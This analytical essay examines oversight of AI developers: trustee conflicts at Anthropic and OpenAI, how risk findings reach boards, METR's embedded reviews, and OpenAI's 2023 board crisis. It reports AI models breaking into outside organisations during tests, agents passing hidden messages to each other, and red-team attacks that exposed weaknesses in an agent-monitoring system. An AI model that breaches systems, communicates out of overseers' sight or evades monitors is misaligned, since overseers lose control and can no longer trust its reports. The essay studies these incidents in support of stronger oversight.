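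Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's first global affairs chief, reports to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. As a trustee, he had shared the power to elect most of the directors who supervise her.

The trustee went straight from the Trust to a role at Anthropic, so no cooling-off period applied in practice. Anthropic wrote that he had stepped down to join the company and that the Trust would choose a successor under its normal process. The company did not mention a cooling-off rule or a waiver of one. Because the trust agreement was unpublished, outsiders could not tell whether such a rule existed.

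Nothing public suggests Cuéllar did anything improper. He is well qualified for the job, and an executive who has spent months thinking about the company's public mission might be a good influence on it. But his plans in January suggest the offer came up while he was a trustee. During those months the Trust elected Narasimhan to the board and chose Bernanke as a trustee. Anthropic did not disclose when the talks began or whether Cuéllar withdrew from the Trust's business after they started.

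Such a move also affects the trustees who stay. Anthropic calls them independent because they have no financial stake in the company, but they now know that a trustee can become a senior executive without waiting. The possibility of a future salary is also a financial interest. A two-year wait would largely deal with this, as would a simpler rule that trustees must report any approach about a job and stop voting while it is under discussion. The simpler rule would be less restrictive, since it would still let the company hire people like Cuéllar.

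### From Anthropic's Trust to OpenAI's safety committee

Christiano's career shows how small the pool of qualified overseers is. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and became one of Anthropic's first trustees. In April 2024 he stepped down as a trustee to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and he is a senior technical adviser there.

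The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed him to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. He will attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. He appears to be the second director outside the company's board that the Foundation had promised California.

He keeps his job as a government adviser but, according to a one-sentence footnote to the announcement, will recuse himself in that role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The ban on evaluations is broader than necessary to stop him from favouring OpenAI in a test, but it should also keep him from seeing confidential results on competitors' models while he serves on OpenAI's committee. Some of the recusal was probably compulsory, because US law generally bars federal employees from official matters that affect the finances of an organisation they direct.

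The footnote covers his work for the government but not his work on the committee. If the committee considered a model that CAISI had tested, or a release that the administration strongly wanted, Christiano would be judging a matter in which his other employer has an interest. The announcement does not explain whether he would step aside. It also does not mention whether he holds any OpenAI equity from his years there, a routine question for any former employee.

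Even so, the appointment makes the committee stronger. The appointee left OpenAI's staff about five years ago, so a three-year rule like Nasdaq's would not exclude him, and few people are better able to judge whether a company's safety tests are meaningful. A ban on everyone with past ties to a leading developer would exclude him and most of the people who could replace him. It is better to accept such overseers and publish full rules for handling their conflicts of interest, including those that arise from work before or after they serve.

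### Pressure from government

Governments can put more pressure on an AI company than most investors can, because they are both customers and regulators. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department fell out over what Business Standard calls "military red lines", and the Pentagon blacklisted the company's technology. Anthropic was challenging the decision in court in August. Citing national security, the administration also issued an export control directive that temporarily barred Anthropic from selling its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners.

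A safety mandate may require a company to refuse a government's demands, or to comply with them when the government has found a real danger. Overseers need to tell these cases apart without worrying about losing their positions. Even a government with no formal say over appointments could let the company know that relations would improve if it chose different overseers.

That year Liddell, who had served in the first Trump White House, joined Anthropic's board. The announcement did not specify who appointed him, and loops inferred by elimination that it was the Trust. The timing does not show that the dispute led to his appointment, since his experience as a finance chief is also useful to a company preparing to go public.

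Anthropic was more open about Cuéllar's role. He had worked in Barack Obama's White House, and his new job includes finding common ground with the Trump administration. A spokesperson told Reuters that Anthropic had chosen a consensus builder. It is reasonable to want that skill in an executive who deals with governments, and he no longer has a vote on the Trust.

For each new trustee or director, Anthropic could publish who suggested the candidate, whom the trustees consulted and whether any government official had expressed a view. This rule might discourage officials from making requests, partly because disclosing one would be embarrassing. Staggered terms would also help if they were long enough to outlast most disputes with a single administration.

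### Google's council and pressure from staff

Google's experience in 2019 shows what can happen to overseers who have no security of tenure. On 26 March, the company announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on the ethics of AI. The members included academics, a former US diplomat and the head of a drone company. Google chose all the members and planned four meetings that year.

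One member of Google's council was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her over her public positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google abolished the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

The employees made a serious argument that people whom AI systems might treat unfairly would not get a fair hearing from someone with James's record. Her defenders answered that a council on the social effects of AI ought to include conservatives. Google could have heard both views before the appointment by consulting its staff or publishing a shortlist.

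Google's handling of the dispute was bad for oversight, whichever side was right. It would have offended one group by removing the member and another by keeping her, so it dismissed all eight members. A company that can dismiss a council over an unpopular member can also dismiss it over an unpopular recommendation. Fixed terms, with removal only for listed causes, would have prevented this, but Google had little reason to offer such protection to a council that could only advise.

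### How the devices have worked at newspapers

Newspapers have used independent overseers for decades. A newspaper's new owner often promises not to interfere with the editors, and outsiders are sometimes appointed to hold the owner to that promise.

Rupert Murdoch bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* of London in 1981. As a condition of the government's approval, he agreed not to appoint or dismiss an editor without the consent of a group of independent national directors. About a year later, Harold Evans, whom he had made editor of *The Times*, resigned under pressure from him, which did not require the directors' consent. As Evans recounts in his memoir *Good Times, Bad Times* (1983), the formal guarantees were of little use to an editor whose owner wanted him gone.

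The independent directors had more effect in 2013, when the company wanted John Witherow to edit *The Times*. They withheld their approval for months, amid concern that the owners might merge *The Times* with *The Sunday Times*. Witherow did the job anyway as acting editor until they approved him in September. An AI company whose overseers had to approve its head of safety could get around them in the same way, by appointing an "interim" head. In 2022 the government granted the company's request to be released from all its 1981 undertakings.

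Murdoch's News Corp made a similar agreement in 2007, when it bought Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*. The agreement gave a special committee of five outsiders the right to approve the hiring and dismissal of the newspaper's top editors. News Corp had a say in choosing the first members. One of them, the computer scientist Nicholas Negroponte, ran a charity of which News Corp was a founding backer. A rule limited to shareholdings would not cover that kind of tie.

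The committee's first test came within months of the takeover. Marcus Brauchli, the managing editor, agreed to resign in April 2008, and the committee learned of it only afterwards. Its members complained publicly that the company should have told them earlier, then approved Murdoch's choice of successor, Robert Thomson. The members were well paid and respectable and held a clear legal right, but managers still got the result they wanted by negotiating Brauchli's departure before the committee knew about it. To prevent this, an agreement would have to require the overseers' consent to resignations as well, or at least a private interview between the overseers and the departing executive.

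The strongest of the newspaper arrangements protects the news agency Reuters. When Reuters listed its shares in 1984, it created a company, now called the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, to hold a single Founders Share. That share can outvote all others if someone tries to take control of the agency or weaken its principles of independence. The company's directors act as trustees of those principles. A nominating committee that has included judges of the European Court of Human Rights selects the directors, so the agency's owner cannot simply fill the board with its own people.

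Reuters also had a rule that no shareholder could own more than 15%. In 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson offered to buy the agency in a deal that would give the Thomson family's holding company a majority of the combined business. The trustees agreed to waive the limit. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to survive on its own. He may well have been right, and the family has since supported the principles. Anthropic's trustees could face a similar argument, since the company maintains that its safety work depends on its commercial success. Rules on terms, pay and shareholdings would not stop a trustee from sincerely accepting that argument.

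## What overseers are told and how they can check it

Even overseers with no conflict of interest can judge only what they hear about. Anthropic's trustees and the members of OpenAI's safety committee have other jobs, and nearly everything they know about their company comes from the managers they supervise. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that Sam Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but honest managers can also leave overseers badly informed.

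### From the test team to the overseers

Suppose that in 6 of 200 attempts, a tester gets a new model to give useful advice on making a chemical weapon. Several people will handle this result before an overseer sees it.

Someone has to notice a problem before overseers can be told about it, and companies do miss problems. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. No overseer could have asked a useful question about the gap during those months.

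Suppose a tester finds that a model gave six alarming answers. Her team leader may reasonably want to repeat the test, since a faulty set-up could explain them, but that takes time and the company may not delay the launch. The writer of the risk report might then summarize the result as "The model occasionally gave partial assistance", which is accurate but much less alarming than the answers themselves. An executive reviewing the draft might add, also accurately, that a filter would have caught most of them. The overseers receive only this summary, within a document that may be very long, such as Anthropic's 186-page August report.

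Even if everyone acts in good faith, small losses add up as warnings pass from person to person. If four people in a row each pass on nine in ten of the warnings that matter, overseers hear roughly two-thirds of them (0.9⁴) and can't tell which are missing. With two people in the chain, they would hear 81%. This is the main reason to give overseers a way to hear from people closer to the tests.

### The trustees' right to ask for more

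Anthropic's agreement with its trustees lets them request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose, according to the lawyers who drafted it, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023. The lawyers say the company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense or effort that manifestly exceeds the benefit to the Trust.

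The second ground is narrow, since the words "clearly" and "manifestly" would make it hard for Anthropic to reject an ordinary request as too much trouble. Neither example covers trade secrets, and the need to keep training methods from competitors is a weak reason to hide them from trustees who owe the company confidentiality. But the lawyers offered these only as examples, and Anthropic has not published the agreement, so it may contain other grounds or have changed since 2023. The lawyers also do not explain in their post who decides whether a refusal is justified.

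The directors whom the trustees elect have a separate right under Delaware law, like any director, to inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their position. But neither right helps much if overseers do not know there is anything to ask about, so they also need reports they do not have to request.

### What Anthropic's policy sends to the board and the Trust

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets out what each body receives. The main document is the Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them.

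| Subject | Board | Trust | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, with managers' decisions and internal feedback | Receives it | Receives it | Promptly after managers approve it |
| Risk Report that depends heavily on comparison with competitors | Must approve it | Must approve it | As part of the approval |
| Briefings on training, tests, safeguards and risks | Not specified | Receives them | "Regularly" |
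| Staff reports of possible breaches of the policy | Receives updates | Not specified | Quarterly, or promptly if a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk |
| Roadmap of safety goals | Receives it | Receives it | No fixed date |
| Changes to the policy | Must approve them | Gives advice | When managers propose them |

The overseers usually learn of a decision after managers have made it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. Both are co-founders, so they also vote in Founder LLC.

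Anthropic needs the overseers' consent only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already create most of it. Involving overseers here makes sense, since a company could use the argument to justify almost anything its competitors do. But the policy lets the responsible scaling officer settle questions of interpretation, so a manager may decide whether the overseers get a vote.

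Risk Reports can also be slow. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and each has a cut-off date that can be up to 30 days before publication. A problem that testers find just after a cut-off date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months. The trustees may hear about it sooner at a briefing, though briefings held "regularly" could be weekly or twice a year.

Anthropic added the requirement for regular briefings on 29 April 2026. The same update, according to Anthropic's change log (2026), gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The power to request a review is probably the trustees' most valuable information right, because they can use it whether or not managers think a review is necessary. Thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not used it for the August report, and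 says that in their place he would use it next time. The trustees may have thought a review unnecessary, since outsiders were already examining parts of the report.

### Ways around the managers

Overseers could also hear from internal auditors, staff, outside reviewers, or evaluators whom an outside organisation places inside the company. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has argued for internal auditors. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, does most of the published outside review and evaluation at Anthropic.

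| Channel | Who chooses it | What it sees | Whom it tells | May it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, as Schuett proposes | The board, usually through its audit committee | The company's records and staff | The board | Normally not |
| Anthropic's reporting line for staff | The employee picks a recipient | Whatever the employee knows | Usually executives, who update the board | Only Anthropic, if it wishes |
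| Formal outside review of a Risk Report | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The report, with redactions only for legal reasons | Anthropic and the public | Yes, except confidential information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see | Anthropic and the public | Yes, with narrow redactions |

Only internal audit has the board as its main audience. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett uses a model common in banks and other large companies. The people who run an activity manage its risks, specialists in risk and compliance challenge how they do so, and internal auditors check the work of both. The auditors are company employees, but they report directly to the board, so the managers they criticise should not control their pay or careers.

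An auditor could test the chain of reports described above by picking 20 findings at random from the testers' own records and looking for each in the papers that reached the board. If managers had dropped one finding in ten, the auditor would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one omission. A small office could realistically do this, because the auditor would not need to be better than the testers at judging models.

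Schuett acknowledges that audit adds friction and that senior managers can capture the auditors. Auditors must also be able to recognise bad practice, and few people have audited a frontier AI developer. These seem like reasons to start small. Most developers have not yet made even a small start in writing. Seven of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored 0% on internal audit.

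Under its policy, Anthropic commissions an outside firm about once a year to check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The firm might confirm that managers sent a report to the Trust on time, but it does not assess whether the report was right.

### Staff who report problems

A tester who thinks her finding has disappeared can report a possible breach of Anthropic's policy, anonymously if she prefers. She can choose between the responsible scaling officer and at least one executive who does not report to him. If her complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one of the possible recipients must be a board member. Anthropic promises to protect her from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop her from raising safety concerns publicly.

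This design is sensible for complaints about a junior manager, but less so for complaints about a decision that the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made together, because executives still investigate most reports before the board gets its quarterly update. The policy also gives trustees no role. Letting staff write to the chair of the Trust, who has no financial interest in the outcome, would be a simple improvement.

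California's SB-53 now requires something similar of all large developers, including OpenAI. They must give staff who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. That is a long interval, because a company can train and release a model within a quarter. Both systems depend on an employee recognising that something is wrong. The tester with the six bad answers might think, perhaps correctly, that her managers had dealt with them.

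### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers can examine a whole argument without waiting for someone to complain. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The argument also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), so someone with only the public version could not have checked it.

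METR's reviews of the August report followed on 20 October and 5 November. The first covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

Two organisations reached the same answer, which an overseer might find reassuring. But a faulty method can give the right answer while models are too weak to do much damage, then give the same answer after they become dangerous. METR's criticism therefore matters more for the next report than for the one METR reviewed.

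For its more troubling November review, METR also spent about eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, although it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story.

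The estimate almost exactly matches a threshold in Anthropic's own policy, which calls for much stronger safeguards if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this threshold as a very high bar. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it appeared to have been crossed, but Anthropic decides whether it has. If Anthropic agrees, it must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers models past the threshold and has important redactions. McCandlish promised that an analysis of whether the threshold had been crossed would follow in the coming weeks.

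METR could not publish most of the evidence it considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it from METR's report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster.

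That is a good reason to keep details from the public but not from the trustees, who should be able to read all 100 pages. It is unknown whether they have. The policy requires managers to pass on internal feedback about a Risk Report to the board and the Trust, but the same clause does not mention outside feedback, an omission that adding two words would fix.

Outside reviews are also late and incomplete. METR's two reviews appeared about ten and twelve weeks after the August report, and in between METR had already evaluated a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, before its release. Even the formal process in Anthropic's policy gives reviewers 30 days, starting up to a week after the overseers receive the report. Some models get less scrutiny. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the unpublished evidence on chemical and biological risks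 from Mythos 5.1.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Within days, OpenAI agreed to do so. An evaluator with this access could see test results before managers summarised them, and would not have to guess which documents to request.

Anthropic and OpenAI were more cautious in private. As late as 5 October they were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They worried that evaluators might take secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what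 they published. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's terms with METR, announced later that month, are better than those early positions. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute those redactions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

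Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier will let evaluators publish without approval but give them less access than METR has. Anthropic presents the approval requirement as temporary, while new evaluators learn how its models work. But an evaluator hoping to move to a higher tier has a reason to be agreeable in its first report.

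Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors work for an authority that the bank did not choose and that can order it to change, while METR works by invitation and can only publish. The arrangement would be closer to bank supervision if the trustees appointed the evaluators and received their reports first, but the reported terms include neither.

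One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same exercise at Anthropic in March. Exercises like these give a safety committee evidence that managers did not produce, if someone sends it to the committee.

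### The dispute over METR's funding

In September, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR's funding creates a conflict of interest. He traced the money to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose Anthropic shares, Bass says, help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegations without checking them. It also cited a Forbes estimate that the donated stake could be as much as 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation.

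Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all the shares and that he got no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Daniela Amodei is married to Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky.

METR does not appear to have answered Bass directly. It states in its published policy that it has never accepted payment for assessments that identify a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It does accept free access to models and computing credits from the developers it assesses. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

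The allegation identifies a possible incentive but includes no evidence that the incentive changed a finding. METR's conduct suggests that it did not. On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic's risk report understated how fast AI development was accelerating. Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, and an evaluator trying to protect a funder's shares would have been unlikely to publish that criticism then.

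Still, Anthropic's rules bar a formal reviewer if the organisation, the people doing the review or their superiors have a financial interest in Anthropic, but they do not cover its donors. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing what share of its income comes from people or foundations with stakes in the companies it assesses. The field is small enough for other ties to matter too. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, used to be an Anthropic trustee and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

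### When overseers heard about the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's statement of 21 July was the first public sign that its safety committee knew of the Hugging Face incident. It came ten weeks after the agents began leaving each other messages and about eight weeks after some staff noticed. The committee may have heard earlier, but OpenAI has not published the date of the first briefing.

The outside account of the incident also went through OpenAI, which changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which draws on Reuters. Researchers said that the main findings stayed the same. A committee could check that if it received the version from before these changes.

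Even less is public about what Anthropic's overseers were told. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It has not published when it told the board or the trustees, and its policy sets no deadline for reporting an incident to either body. The policy requires it to notify the board promptly of confirmed policy breaches that involve a material safety risk, but a test that goes wrong may not breach the policy.

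How managers describe an incident matters as much as the date. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from the letter, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. If the trustees heard the same explanation, managers soon qualified what they had been told.

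Both companies could require managers to tell the chair of each oversight body within, say, 72 hours of any employee learning that a model has entered an outside system without permission, and to attach the original logs. Counting from when any employee knew would keep managers from extending the deadline by debating the cause. This rule would not have revealed OpenAI's message board in May, because nobody had yet connected the messages with a break-in. To learn about the message board then, the committee would have needed its own representative among the people reading the logs.

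## Removing a chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in 2023

Overseers who stop believing their chief executive can ask for better reports, but they may eventually have to replace him. OpenAI's board tried this on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The directors had the votes and the legal right to act, so the case is the clearest test so far of an overseer's strongest power at an AI developer.

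### Six directors, four votes

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., governed the whole organisation, including the commercial subsidiary that sold ChatGPT. Microsoft, the subsidiary's largest investor, put in $13 billion over five years, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. But investors had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

That board had six members. Three were executives: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They held no equity in OpenAI, according to the company's announcement of the dismissal (OpenAI (2023)). Sutskever held equity, and in 2026 he estimated his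 stake at about $7 billion (Wang (2026), *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession for unrelated reasons, which gave Sutskever and the three independent directors four of the six remaining votes.

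### What the directors said they had not been told

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for directors to do their job. It gave no examples, but several emerged later in interviews and in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT. Toner told a podcast in 2024 that the board learned of it on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

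Other examples bear more directly on safety. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

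The directors also believed Altman had tried to turn them against each other. In October 2023, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should leave the board, but that director denied saying so, according to Field and Lopatto's trial coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026). Sutskever had himself supported her departure at one point. Toner therefore voted on whether to keep a chief executive who had discussed removing her, which made it easier to portray the decision as personal.

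Any one of these episodes could have an innocent explanation, and Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". The directors argued that there were too many such episodes. The GPT-4 approvals seem the most serious, because a part-time board has to rely on what managers tell it about a safety review.

### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They announced the decision on Friday. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay as an employee. He resigned that day, and three more people then left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

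By Saturday the directors were discussing whether to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and let Anthropic's leaders run it. Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, and said he opposed the idea while the other directors were more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner testified that the merger was worth considering among a "set of difficult options".

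The board was also negotiating with Altman about his return. Those talks failed on Sunday, and late that night the directors made Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive. The same night, Microsoft agreed to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023).

Staff responded on Monday with a letter saying the signatories might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. An early count by Tech Monitor (2023) gave 505 signatures from about 700 employees. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

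D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner resisted Altman's return through Monday, then agreed to it on Tuesday 21 November. On 29 November OpenAI announced a new board chaired by the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, with D'Angelo and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers as the other members. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman did not get his board seat back at first. He told staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

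### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to investigate, and in December it hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust between him and the directors, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also criticised the directors for moving quickly, without warning important stakeholders, completing an inquiry or letting Altman respond, and for not foreseeing that the company might collapse.

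The summary also describes the board's public statement as an accurate account of its reasons. This is not a finding that Altman had misled anyone, since the directors could have stated their reasons accurately and still been mistaken about him.

Toner's account and the finding on product safety can both be right. Directors who catch a chief executive misreporting a safety review may have no objection to the product, but they can no longer rely on what he tells them about the next review. If their role is to oversee safety, that is reason enough to consider replacing him.

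The committee members owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, which made them an awkward choice to review whether he should have been removed. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. Zilis complained that the public never learned what had really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Publishing the report, with names removed where necessary, would have addressed her complaint. After the review, the new board declared its full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined it along with three new directors.

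### What the Musk lawsuit added

Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and a jury sided with Altman in 2026. The newsletter Sources reported that thousands of pages of evidence became public before the trial, including parts of depositions from most of the people involved. This evidence shows far more about how the board prepared to remove Altman than was public before.

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to those three directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought that if Altman heard of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

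Sutskever had checked very little of the memo. He wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, citing a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo also covered a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through an internal safety board. When lawyers asked whether the model had gone through it, he didn't know. He had named several people the directors might want to interview, but could not recall any discussion of interviewing them. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation", and he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

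Toner's testimony supports the same conclusion. The directors did not hear from Altman or Brockman, look at their personnel files or consult Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the episode "amateur city" and testified that he had no warning and could not get specific reasons from the directors afterwards.

Murati testified that Altman had at times deceived her and others, but also that she wanted him to stay and had pressed the board to justify his removal more fully. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, she told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

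Several of these witnesses have interests of their own. Murati runs a competing start-up. Sutskever still has his stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, but his evidence is more believable because it is damaging to him.

### Poor preparation and explanation

The four directors could dismiss Altman, but they needed most of the staff to accept the change, since employees could refuse to work for his successor. The directors did little to win them over.

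The board was relying on Murati without having secured her support. Toner testified that Murati would not stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati never told her team how much her complaints had influenced it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said the board had not followed a process that people could trust. The board and Murati were apparently each waiting for the other to justify the dismissal to the staff.

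Altman's side was quicker to give employees its account. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". Field reports that the board wrote in a second statement on Sunday that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. This explanation was still much vaguer than the one Altman was giving employees.

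A fuller statement on the Friday might have helped, but the directors had not checked enough of their evidence to publish it safely. Interviewing the people named in the memo first would have risked alerting Altman, so secrecy was defensible. A better option would have been to put him on paid leave while an outside law firm spent a few weeks interviewing witnesses, including him. Staff might still have protested, but they could not have complained that he had no hearing. The directors could also have tried to negotiate his resignation. He texted Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", though he may not have meant it.

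### The employees' share sale

When the board dismissed the chief executive, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares that would value the company at about $86 billion. The sale was a rare chance for many employees to turn shares in a private company into cash, and the dismissal threatened both the price and the sale itself.

The size and timing of the sale make it a plausible motive, but it is hard to show how many people signed because of it. The signatories wrote about the mission and the directors' competence, as they probably would have whatever their reasons. Recent recruits with little to sell presumably signed too, since almost everyone did. Leaving for Microsoft would also have put the value of employees' OpenAI shares at risk, so the sale gave them a strong reason to threaten to leave but a weaker one to actually go.

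The board could have waited until the employees' share sale closed, or asked the buyers to commit to the purchase regardless of who was chief executive. But waiting would have made it easier for employees to resign, because they would already have had the money from their shares.

### Loyalty to Altman

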